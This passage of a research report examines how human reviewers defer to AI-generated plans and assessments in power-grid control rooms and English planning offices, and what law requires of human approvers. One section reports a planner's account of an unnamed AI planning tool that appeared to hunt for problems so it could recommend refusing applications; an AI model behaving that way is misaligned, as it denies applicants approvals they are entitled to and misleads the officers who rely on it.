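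Expertise helped mainly against commission errors. The less experienced radiologists more often accepted a category that was too high, but omission errors were similar at all levels of experience. This is discouraging for plan review, where experienced reviewers are often relied on to catch problems that the software's scores leave out.

The effects of knowing about AI are less clear than those of knowing about the task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 people in the study that supplied the cadets' comparison group. People with a moderate knowledge of AI deferred to it most, while those with little knowledge tended to reject its advice and those with the most knowledge relied on it more appropriately. In the later comparison with cadets, knowledge of AI made no significant difference. A short course on how planning software works might therefore make reviewers trust it more without making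 them better at finding its mistakes.

Relying on AI may also weaken the expertise that protects people from its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6 per cent three months after AI was introduced. This result fits the decline among people who planned flights only with automation, although the doctors were studied in their ordinary work.

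Workload raises deference mainly by making AI advice harder to check. Romeo and Conti draw on a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people trust automation more than they should when verifying it is complicated, even if they have nothing else to do. Giving control-room operators fewer other tasks would therefore only partly help if checking one plan means tracing power flows through a dozen substations.

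The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. Cao and colleagues gave 40 people different amounts of time before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. The AI influenced people more when they had less time to decide, and people trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study the case beforehand. The effect was weaker on a spatial reasoning task than on one about estimating quantities. But Rosbach and colleagues cite work in which people relied on automation less when time was short, perhaps because checking the advice takes time. The pathologists had ten seconds per image, close to the 14 seconds per plan that a grid planner would have for a list of 133, but a plan contains much more to read.

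Romeo and Conti find little experimental support for the idea that accountability affects automation bias, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the things that seem to, and many organisations expect a named, accountable reviewer to check more carefully. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. In the emissions experiment, offering a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect on accuracy.

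A reminder on a screen and a 75-pence bonus are much weaker forms of accountability than having to sign a plan that might black out a city. Stronger accountability could have a larger effect, but not necessarily a good one, because a reviewer who fears blame may find it safer to approve the software's recommendation than to overrule it and be wrong.

### Explanations and first impressions

Romeo and Conti found that explanations of AI advice often raise trust without improving decisions. Some radiologists in the studies they reviewed saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

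Making explanations longer or shorter does not solve the problem of overreliance. In a study of personnel selection, Cecil and colleagues found that complicated explanations were hard to process. Jacobs and colleagues studied 220 psychiatrists and found that very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations can reduce overreliance. People used them when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

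These results are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on how much checking it saves. In a hard maze, a clear explanation can let someone check the AI's answer without solving the maze themselves. A statement that a switching plan "relieves the evening peak" saves no checking, because the operator still has to look up the loads. A display of the two power lines closest to their limits, with the failure that would overload each, saves the operator some of that work.

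The form of a score can also affect how much people check. In the study by Kupfer and colleagues, some people saw a single matching score for each job candidate and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those who saw the single score checked less, although their decisions were no worse. Rankings of plans often combine several objectives into one total score, which may also discourage checking.

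Sources conflict on how much early experience with an AI system affects later reliance on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that first interactions strongly shape later behaviour. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people, those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Task experts were particularly sensitive to the order. However, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and found no meaningful effect on how people responded to the next seven.

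The null result comes from a much larger experiment, so it is hard to dismiss as chance. Perhaps three examples were too few, or perhaps first impressions matter less when the evidence is on the same screen as the suggestion. Participants could always check the emissions table, whatever they thought of the AI. Reviewers of grid or city plans more often have to trust the software's calculations, so their early experience of a tool may matter more.

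*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes the causes of automation bias and the remedies for it as scientifically uncertain. Romeo and Conti's review does little to reduce that uncertainty for plan review. Almost a third of its 35 experiments come from healthcare, and none is set in infrastructure planning. They also searched for papers that mention automation bias, overreliance or cognitive bias, and excluded conference papers and preprints, so the proportion of studies that found deference is weak evidence of how common deference is.

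### From single suggestions to plans

Nearly all these tasks have a right answer, but a choice between two Pareto-optimal plans may not. So the finding most likely to apply to reviewing plans is the one from the police officers, that people accept advice that fits what they already think. When the aims are contested, a reviewer's existing views have more influence on which recommendations seem reasonable.

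The cadets learned immediately whether each practice answer was right, but reviewers of city and infrastructure plans get feedback later, if at all. A grid operator finds out the next day whether a line overloaded, but not whether another plan would have worked better, and the faults of a district layout may take ten years to appear. Reviewers who rarely learn of the software's mistakes have little chance to become averse to it, or to learn when they should be. Even feedback may not be enough. Tatasciore and Loft gave students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles feedback intended to adjust their trust in a recommender, and it did not help them recognise bad advice.

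A list of alternatives makes it easier to disagree with the first plan, because a reviewer can choose the second instead of drawing a new one. But the reviewer also has more plans to check, and difficult checking is among the better-supported causes of deference. A long list of complicated plans could therefore produce more deference than a single suggestion does. The pilots' route choices suggest a similar effect, as several pilots rejected an alternative on one criterion and returned to the computer's route.

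These percentages do not carry over to planning software. The pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, and half of the advice to the cadets was wrong. Good planning software should fail much less often, and people may be less watchful when it does. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

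Suppose that two in 100 evening switching plans are flawed, and that an operator approves 18 per cent of the flawed ones, the rate at which the public followed wrong advice about aircraft. An operator who checked one plan every evening would then approve one or two flawed plans a year. If long experience of good plans doubled that approval rate to 36 per cent, the operator would approve two or three, and nobody could tell the difference from a year's records.

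## What is known about reviewers in control rooms and planning offices?

Few researchers have watched professionals review machine-made plans where they normally work. The best-studied control-room group is the eight senior operators who use GridOptions at TenneT. All eight took part in a 2025 evaluation, so the results do not depend on which operators volunteered.

### TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions

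Viebahn and colleagues met the operators one at a time in the control room. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about AI tools and then worked through 11 small tasks in the software. The researchers noted whether the operator managed each task alone, needed help or failed. Three of the eight operators later carried out broader tasks in their own way in recorded sessions. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the small tasks and the third for weaker results, to check whether familiarity with the tool made a difference.

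| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Completing the small tasks, with or without help |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Confidence in AI tools and willingness to use them daily |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | How easy the operators found the software to use |
| Workload | 0 | 3 | Mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration |
| Match with expected steps | 100 | 3 | Whether operators used the software as its designers intended |

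Each small task had a list of correct steps, and the researchers checked whether the operator could find them. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The score of 90 therefore means that the operators could navigate the software. None of these scores measures whether an operator chose a good plan.

All three operators rated their workload at the bottom of the scale, a result that is harder to interpret. Software that takes over a tedious search should reduce mental effort, but actually comparing two dozen plans with different advantages is demanding. The test situations may have been easy for people who know the grid so well, or the operators may have done little comparing.

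In the recorded sessions, the operators first chose a day and a version of the forecast, and opened a table showing what would happen if the grid stayed in its default configuration. They found the hours with congestion, then opened a more detailed table to see which parts of the grid would overload and by how much. They added the software's plans to the overview only after these checks, picked the best plan there, and opened its detailed loads. They then looked at the substation drawing unless they already knew the switching actions.

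One clear advantage of this order is that the operators study the problem before they see a suggested solution, whereas the pilots in the automatic group had a suggested route from the start. However, the operators pick a plan from the summary table and examine its details afterwards. A check at that stage can reveal an overload in the chosen plan but is unlikely to reveal that another plan on the list was better.

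The evaluation does not show whether operators exercised independent judgement because, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, no test situation contained a less ideal recommendation. An operator who approved the best-looking plan on sight could have scored as well as one who checked every load. The researchers suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and correct poor recommendations. They also say that GridOptions reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance by presenting evidence for and against a range of plans, but the evaluation did not test this. Two of the five researchers, Viebahn and Ayedh, work for TenneT, and Viebahn also helped develop the software.

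### What operators check during a shift

A study of ordinary work gives a better idea of what operators check, although it measured very little. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room for the 110- and 150-kilovolt grid. Koster also spoke with four of them, two senior and two regular, and relied on notes and sketches because TenneT did not allow photographs or recordings in the room.

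The operators constantly compared sources. For example, they might check a predicted overload against electricity prices, because producers tend to cut output when prices fall and the overload may then disappear without any switching. Koster found that operators verify both the software's output and their own choice before they act, and linked this to their responsibility for the result. The operators consulted GridOptions, which was still at an early stage, to compare its options with their own judgement.

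An independent reviewer would use the tool this way. But Koster did not count how often operators followed the tool's advice, and eight hours of observation would have been too short to learn much from a count. The operators also knew that someone was watching them and asking for their reasons, which may have made them more careful.

Comparing two tools is useful only if they do not share an error. GridOptions takes its data from PowerFactory, the program that forecasts the loads on the grid. If the forecast is wrong, the predicted overloads and the plans' scores will both be wrong, and an operator who compares them will find that they agree.

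One incident during the observations shows how this could happen. The load on part of the grid rose to 110 per cent of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator prepared a backup plan and waited. When the load reached 120 per cent, he simulated two switching options, found neither was enough, and isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left the grid less able to withstand a failure. He then arranged for two producers to reduce their output.

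While waiting for this to take effect, he looked for the cause. He compared the declared schedule with live measurements and found that a facility that had declared zero output was producing 70 megawatts. An operator reviewing plans the evening before does not have live measurements, and so could check every load in every plan and still approve one based on the false declaration.

Koster's step-by-step account of the incident does not mention GridOptions. It shows a skilled operator generating and testing his own options, which is evidence of his expertise but not of how he would review someone else's options. In such emergencies, operators sometimes had time to watch only the bar charts of line loading. They explored causes and alternatives in quieter periods, so the evening review probably gives them a better chance to exercise independent judgement than a review during an overload.

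The operators also had few ways to ask their tools to try something different. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose an interface for this in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. An operator who liked one substation's configuration could keep it and ask the software to plan the rest of the grid around it. When planning for the next day, an operator could have the software test a plan made for one weather forecast under a different one.

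These are designs, and the paper does not report how well operators review plans with them. The first proposal would make it easier to amend a plan, but in the flight-planning experiment some pilots who could set their own limits and request a route still chose the poor one. The second addresses a weakness in GridOptions, which scores plans against a single forecast.

### An American engineer who ignored the advice

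Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, came closer to testing how someone responds to poor advice about a power grid. Their software, ACAT, recommends actions that would prevent overloads or voltage problems if a piece of equipment failed. It gives one sequence of actions, not a ranked list.

The evidence comes from one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew control-room operation. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one study.

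After a day of training, the engineer dealt with seven simulated emergencies, with ACAT's recommendation in some runs and without it in others. He always had an operations manual and a separate console where he could test a solution before applying it. The researchers told him he could ignore the recommendations, and he often did.

He had good reasons. ACAT often recommended load shedding (cutting off some customers' electricity), which operators treat as a last resort, and he resolved every scenario without it. ACAT also identified places on the grid by number rather than by the names operators use, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could assess it. He said this took longer than solving the problem himself.

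This is the clearest case in the control-room studies of a reviewer rejecting doubtful advice about a grid, but it's weak evidence that reviewers would catch a flawed switching plan. Unnecessary load shedding conflicts with a rule any operator knows, and the engineer was new to the software. Someone who has approved hundreds of good plans would find it much harder to notice an overload in a single hour of the next one.

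The engineer's trust in the tool stayed low even when it may have helped him. On a five-point scale, his average ratings in five of the seven scenarios were between 1.7 and 2.3 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the written procedures. In one of these scenarios, the researchers scored the disruption to the grid at 369 when he worked without ACAT and 182 when he resolved the problem with it. A repeat run without the tool scored 285, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

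He also ran more checks in that scenario when he had the recommendation, and took 918 seconds instead of 468. He again checked more and took longer with ACAT in another scenario. A person who doubts the software may therefore spend more time on a case than someone working without it, because they have an extra proposal to examine. Organisations that introduce planning software to save time may be tempted to discourage this checking.

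His independence did not always lead to a good result. In one scenario he found a complete solution on the test console, then left out a step on the live console because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some parts of the simulated grid remained outside their limits, and by more than when he had worked without ACAT. He had departed from his own tested solution, so the error did not come from following the software. A planned-defect count that recorded only how often reviewers resist bad advice would not include mistakes like this.

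Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, has also prepared for wider tests. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload, but it contains no results from operators.

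The project has also built software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test whether the AI can handle them. Researchers could use the same software to test reviewers. They could show an operator a recommendation that a simulated disturbance had spoiled, which would be a planted-defect test with a realistic defect.

### PlanAssist in English planning offices

Planning officers in England have begun to review AI-written assessments of householder applications, which are for home alterations such as extensions, loft conversions and conservatories. PlanAssist, formerly Augmented Planning Decisions, writes the assessments. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud built it with Faculty, a British AI company, and the government.

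PlanAssist drafts a single assessment of the building work a homeowner proposes. It does not give the planning officer a ranked list of alternatives. Evidence from PlanAssist is therefore about how planning professionals review a single AI recommendation, and applying it to ranked plans requires some care.

*Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, a report by the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, describes how the software processes an application. It checks that the applicant has supplied the required documents and drawings, compares the application with local and national policy and with constraints such as tree protection orders, and looks for objections from neighbours. It then drafts a report with references, which the officer can edit before deciding.

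Accounts of the tool differ on how much judgement it exercises. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), describes the tool's work as administrative and says that the officer still weighs competing considerations. But in Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*, a director at Barnet Council says the tool makes a provisional assessment and drafts the foundations of a report. MHCLG's summary of press reports, *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026), notes that the Telegraph expected the tool to suggest decisions.

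The difference between an administrative check and a provisional assessment matters because the assessment already contains judgements. Checking that a drawing has a scale bar is administrative, but two competent officers might disagree about whether an extension would leave the neighbour's kitchen too dark. An officer who reads the software's answer to that question first no longer starts from the drawings alone.

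Planning officers can overrule the software. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* reports that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision. Approving a draft takes less work than reversing it, because an officer who disagrees has to write new reasons. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people flagged fewer errors when they also had to correct them.

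There is also a risk of omission errors. Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* says that AI tools now generate some of the complaints officers receive, and that the volume is higher than ever. An officer with 40 long objections to read has a strong reason to rely on the draft's summary of them. If the draft leaves out the only letter that mentions a shared drain, nothing in the report will prompt the officer to look for it. Haycock (2026) explains in *AI In Planning Casework* that the Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals, requires councils that use AI to summarise objections for its casework to provide the originals too.

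### The results of the pilots

Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing the prototype in May 2026. In June the ministry said it would decide at the end of the summer whether to extend the tests to nine more councils. It later added 12, including Bristol, Newcastle, Cumberland and Westminster, bringing the total to 15. OKDIARIO reports that the new councils will join in three groups during a 12-month phase with real applications, and that the government hopes to offer the tool throughout England by the end of 2027. Councils will not have to use it.

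Larter and Thacker (2026), in the Google DeepMind announcement *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, say that PlanAssist reduced assessment times by up to 58 per cent in the first pilots. According to OKDIARIO, Google DeepMind also says that officers in these pilots approved more than 70 per cent of PlanAssist's reports without changes.

"Up to" means that 58 per cent is the largest reduction, and the average may be smaller. The figure also refers to the time spent assessing an application, not the time a homeowner waits. The government wants to cut the wait from eight weeks to four, but an application spends part of those eight weeks in a queue or out for consultation.

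A reduction of this size does not necessarily mean that officers think less about each case. Suppose an officer used to spend 70 minutes finding policies and checking paperwork, then 50 minutes judging the proposal. If software took over all the searching and checking, and the officer still spent 50 minutes judging the proposal, the assessment would take 58 per cent less time. The reduction would be the same if the officer spent 35 minutes tidying the software's draft and only 15 judging the proposal. To tell these cases apart, councils would have to record how officers spend the remaining time.

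Some of the paperwork may also have helped the officer's judgement. The pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg, so they noticed how close it came to the storm. An officer who searches the drawings for a missing measurement may likewise notice a window that overlooks the garden next door. It is unknown whether officers lose such chances, but the ministry does not account for this possibility when it describes the work as a burden.

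The 70 per cent figure counts reports left unchanged, so it only approximates how often officers accepted the software's recommendation. An officer might rewrite a paragraph and still accept the recommendation, so agreement on decisions could be well above 70 per cent. High agreement would be unsurprising, because Google DeepMind considers most of these applications simple to approve. If nine in ten deserved approval, software that always recommended approval would be right 90 per cent of the time.

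Like any agreement rate, the figure is also very weak evidence of how many errors officers catch. The edits to the remaining reports may have corrected serious mistakes or only improved the wording.

MHCLG reports that planners who tried the tool thought it made their jobs faster and more satisfying. That is a good reason to continue the trial, but it doesn't measure the quality of review. Neither do the TenneT operators' high usability scores, or pilots' liking for a tool that sometimes led them between two storms.

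### An assessor that looked for reasons to refuse

One planner's account of another AI system shows that careful review can detect a tendency to recommend refusal. *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) reports evidence that Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, gave to a London Assembly committee. Kiely had advised an unnamed company bidding for the government's contract. After its software had processed three or four applications, he concluded that it was looking for a problem in each one so that it could recommend refusal. He did not suggest that the software was PlanAssist.

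Kiely compared this with recognising which officer in a team had written a report. A reviewer could easily miss this kind of flaw in a single case, because each refusal might rest on a real policy and a defensible reading of the drawings. The bias would become clear only when someone read several reports together. Kiely noticed it quickly, but the company had hired him to assess its software, which is a different task from that of an officer with a full caseload.

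A consistent bias in the software could also have wider effects than one strict officer's habits. If 15 councils use the same software, their officers all start from drafts with the same bias, whether towards refusal or approval. Comparing officers within a council would not reveal the bias, because it would affect them all.

A change in English planning rules has made the individual officer's review more important. Since 31 October 2026, officers alone must decide householder applications (Thomson Snell & Passmore, *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions*, 2026). Councils can no longer send a disputed loft conversion to a committee of elected councillors, who might have questioned a report that the officer had accepted. The London Assembly committee is continuing its investigation (London Assembly, *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*, 2026).

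### Missing records

The headline figures from the PlanAssist pilots do not include how often officers reversed a recommendation, how many errors they caught, or how long they spent reading a draft before approving it. The control-room studies do not include equivalent figures for TenneT.

Neither these studies nor the coverage of PlanAssist describes a city or utility that approved a flawed machine-made plan. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because none of the researchers looked for such cases. A mistaken approval looks the same in the records as any other, so a case becomes known only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the plan and finds out that software proposed it.

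In English planning, mistaken refusals are more likely to be discovered than mistaken approvals. A homeowner can appeal against a refusal, but a neighbour cannot appeal against an approval and can only ask a court to review whether it was lawful. A council that judged PlanAssist by appeal results would therefore learn little about extensions that officers wrongly approved.

Councils could answer much of the question by keeping the software's first draft with the officer's final report and classifying each change as wording, a correction of fact or a different decision. This would show what officers correct. To estimate how often they miss errors, councils would need second officers to assess a random sample of the unchanged cases without seeing the draft. If the second officers found no serious errors in 300 of these cases, the true rate among unchanged cases would very probably be below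 1 per cent.

Councils in England receive roughly 240,000 householder applications a year, so even a serious error rate of 1% would mean about 2,400 wrong decisions. Officers working without AI also make mistakes, and nobody can say whether the tool increases or reduces errors until councils measure error rates with and without it.

The expansion is an unusually good opportunity to test whether the tool changes officers' decisions. The 12 new councils will join in three groups, so those that start later can serve as a comparison for those that start earlier. A shift in approval rates after each group joins would show that the tool influences decisions, and the second officers' assessments would help to show whether that influence was good. With about 3,800 applications decided with the tool and as many without it, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in approvals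 from 90 to 88 per cent. They would need more in practice, because applications within one council tend to be similar.

TenneT's problem is that only eight senior operators use the tool. It could record which plan each operator chooses every evening, which others they open and why they reject them. It could also calculate how the rejected plans would have performed with the day's actual wind, sunshine and demand, so operators would learn whether a better choice had been available.

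A planted-defect test could be useful with only eight operators if each reviewed several flawed plans among many sound ones. If all eight caught five flaws out of five, the true rate of missed flaws of that kind would probably be below about 7 per cent. The result would apply to operators paying normal attention only if nobody knew which evenings were part of the test.

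## What do the law and official guidance require of a human approver?

Since the 1970s, California courts have had to decide whether officials used their own judgement when they approved environmental impact reports written by someone else. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires such a report before a public agency approves a project that may significantly affect the environment, and the developer's consultant often writes the draft. An official deciding whether to adopt that draft is in much the same position as a planning officer with an assessment from PlanAssist.

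These reports also compare a preferred project with alternatives, as ranked planning outputs do. *City of Poway v. City of San Diego* (1984), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes the report on Sabre Springs, a plan for 5,290 homes in San Diego. The report covered three alternatives to the whole plan and six changes to parts of it, and concluded that the developer's version was preferable.

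### Independent judgement in California

*Certification of the Final EIR*, Section 15090 of the state guidelines in the California Code of Regulations, requires the agency in charge to certify, before it approves a project, that the environmental impact report (EIR) complies with the California Environmental Quality Act, that the agency's decision-making body has reviewed and considered the information in the report, and that the report reflects the agency's independent judgement and analysis. The underlying statute, *Section 21082.1* of the California Public Resources Code, also requires the agency to review and analyse the report independently.

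The duty still stands but now covers fewer projects. Two recent laws exempted more projects from environmental review, but the legal publisher CEB (2026) explains that the core requirements still apply to the rest. In November 2026 voters rejected a further change that would have created separate procedures for "essential" projects, including energy and transport, and tightened the time limits for review (CBS News, *Prop. 45, measure to change California's environmental review, rejected by voters*).

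In *Friends of La Vina v. County of Los Angeles* (1991), the California Court of Appeal held that an agency may use a report written by someone else if it exercises independent judgement over the analysis. A developer's consultant had drafted both the report on a 220-acre site in Altadena and the county's replies to critics. The trial judge had ruled that the county had to write the report itself, and the appeal court reversed that decision. By the appeal court's reasoning, an agency could presumably adopt text drafted by software, as long as its officials had exercised their own judgement over it.

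One of the three judges dissented, arguing that a consultant whose income depends on pleasing developers has an obvious conflict of interest when answering objections to a developer's project. Software suppliers also have income to protect, and a developer who submits a ranked list of layouts may have set the weights to favour the one it wants to build.

### How much review satisfied the courts

The clearest failure was in Glendale, where the city council rezoned 63 hillside acres for denser housing. The city had assigned environmental reports to a special board, which sent each council member a copy of its report. The council then held a public hearing that ran from 6 p.m. to 3:30 a.m. Yet the minutes of the meeting on the rezoning mentioned environmental factors only once, in general terms, when a councillor cited them as a reason for voting against the project.

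In *Kleist v. City of Glendale* (1976), the California Court of Appeal set aside the rezoning. The judges said that sending councillors a report does not show that they considered it. The developer argued that the council must have considered the report, because it had imposed the conditions its planning commission recommended. The judges replied that the council could just as easily have accepted those recommendations blindly. For the same reason, the rate at which reviewers agree with an AI's ranking does not by itself show that they exercised independent judgement.

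The court also held that the council could not leave the review to the board, partly because voters could not then see what their councillors valued. Perkins Coie's *Does An EIR Have To Be Certified By A City’s Decision-Making Body?* describes a later ruling that likewise prevents a council from delegating certification to a planning commission when the council decides on the project. These rulings protect accountability, but not necessarily the quality of review. For example, a similar rule in a control room would prevent an operator from relying on colleagues' monthly assessment of a switching plan, even if those colleagues had spent far longer on it.

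Kern County's supervisors failed in a different way. They wanted to allow 356 homes in a mountain valley where public agencies had warned that groundwater might run short. The developer's lawyer replied to the criticisms by pointing out that a farm on the land had once raised about 100,000 turkeys a year, and by stating that "all available data" showed the wells to be adequate, without identifying the data. The supervisors adopted this reply despite their own lawyer's serious reservations.

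The reply also did not address a warning that septic tanks might pollute the groundwater. Anyone could have found this gap by comparing the reply with the list of criticisms. The developer's lawyer had drafted the resolution's statement that each supervisor had carefully read an earlier judgment against the county. In *People v. County of Kern* (1976), the California Court of Appeal ordered the county to void the approvals.

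The California Court of Appeal upheld San Diego's approval of the Sabre Springs development. The neighbouring city of Poway had complained that San Diego added only about eight introductory pages to the consultant's report and changed one word, at the developer's request. The court presumed that the officials had done their duty, and Poway had pointed to nothing else in the record that suggested otherwise.

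The *La Vina* judges later summarised the Poway case as approving a report after San Diego had changed one word and added eight pages. That summary makes the standard look lower than it was, because the city's planners had also held seven workshops, and the final plan delayed part of the development and lowered the density next to Poway. A court that looked only at edits to the draft would have missed most of this.

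The Glendale judges accepted the same presumption but held that the evidence had overturned it. A challenger therefore needs some evidence that officials did not review the document, which council minutes rarely provide but planning software logs might. A log showing that an officer approved a 40-page draft ten seconds after opening it would be much stronger evidence than the Glendale minutes. Agencies may see this as a reason not to keep such logs.

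Keeping records also helps officials prove that they checked a draft. In the Altadena case, residents complained that the county's files contained little that its own staff had written. The county answered with statements from a planner and the consultant, who described three further drafts made after county review. The California Court of Appeal could consider these statements because rezoning is a legislative act. When an agency decides an individual case, courts generally look only at the record it made at the time, so an official who checked a draft thoroughly but kept no record of doing so may struggle to prove it.

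A court's finding that an agency did enough review does not establish that the agency judged well. In the Poway case, the judges assessed whether the report gave enough information and declined to decide whether its conclusions were correct.

### Federal reviews written by project sponsors

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) imposes a similar duty on US federal agencies. Since June 2023, section 107(f) has required them to have procedures that let a project's sponsor write its own environmental review under the agency's supervision. The agency must then "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents.

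Section 107 does not define an independent evaluation. Legal Planet's *Having the Fox Guard the Henhouse?*, a June 2023 commentary, asks whether an agency could simply certify that it had made one or would have to write its own assessment of the controversial points. It compares the agency to a trial judge who asks both sides for proposed findings. Appeal courts tend to disapprove when the judge merely signs the winner's version.

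Federal law is more detailed about how quickly agencies must finish. They have two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter environmental assessment. A project sponsor can go to court if the agency is late, but that section of the law sets no minimum time for reading what the sponsor wrote.

In July 2025 Congress added a faster route through environmental review for sponsors who pay a fee. U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews* (2025) sets limits of one year for an impact statement and 180 days for an assessment, even when the sponsor writes the document. If a sponsor pays at the start and takes 150 days to write an assessment, the agency has 30 days left to evaluate it. The fee helps fund the agency's review, since it is 125 per cent of the expected costs, including the cost of supervising the sponsor.

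In 2023, Legal Planet expected courts to be sceptical of sponsor-written reviews if the process lacked credibility. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told courts to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, which made such scepticism harder to act on.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions, as a tool that ranks plans does.

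Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but for grid software the Act doesn't specifically require the logs to show which plans a reviewer opened or why the reviewer chose one.

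Kupfer and colleagues found that a warning about errors prompted more checking, while a reminder of responsibility did not. This favours the approach of Article 14 of the EU AI Act over rules that rely on someone taking responsibility, as NEPA partly does. But Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure whether the people overseeing a system catch its errors. The EU AI Act generally requires two people to separately verify a match made by remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but it has no such rule for infrastructure.

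Many planning tools probably fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety, such as those that monitor water pressure. The list doesn't include software that lays out a city district, or a model that compares national energy systems for 2050, because such a model doesn't manage or operate a supply.

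GridOptions is harder to classify. It helps operators prevent overloads, and a bad plan could contribute to a blackout. But it only recommends plans for an operator to carry out, and separate equipment disconnects a line in danger. Its supplier could argue that it supports safe operation without being a safety component.

A supplier might also rely on an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers, among other things, software that only prepares material for a person to assess. A ranking that changes 30 choices in 100, as in the invented example of a blind baseline, would be hard to describe that way. An experiment that measures independent judgement could therefore also help to decide whether the oversight duties apply.

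The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under that proposal, a grid company installing a high-risk tool now could have about a year before Article 14 applied.

### Meaningful human involvement in data-protection law

European data-protection law comes closer to requiring the human approver to contribute to the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee give token approval to every result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision,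 and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

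This test depends on the score's influence on the decision, not on whether a person signed it. The test is rough, because a high rate of refusals after low scores does not prove deference unless we know how often reviewers would refuse the same cases without seeing the scores. But the court could take the German court's account of the facts as given.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

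If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organisation avoids those duties if it can call its reviewers' involvement meaningful, so it has a reason to overstate their independence and little reason to test it.

Both laws concern personal data, so neither applies to a plan that only rearranges power lines. A householder application is less clear-cut. It names the applicant, and a refusal has legal consequences for them, but the software mainly assesses the proposed building. A tool that scored individual households for relocation would be much more likely to fall under these laws.

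### Disclosing AI in planning evidence

The Planning Inspectorate decides appeals and examines applications for major infrastructure such as power stations. Its guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* (2024), covers material that other people send to the Inspectorate. The guidance gives inspectors information about how people prepared their evidence but does not set out a procedure for reviewing it.

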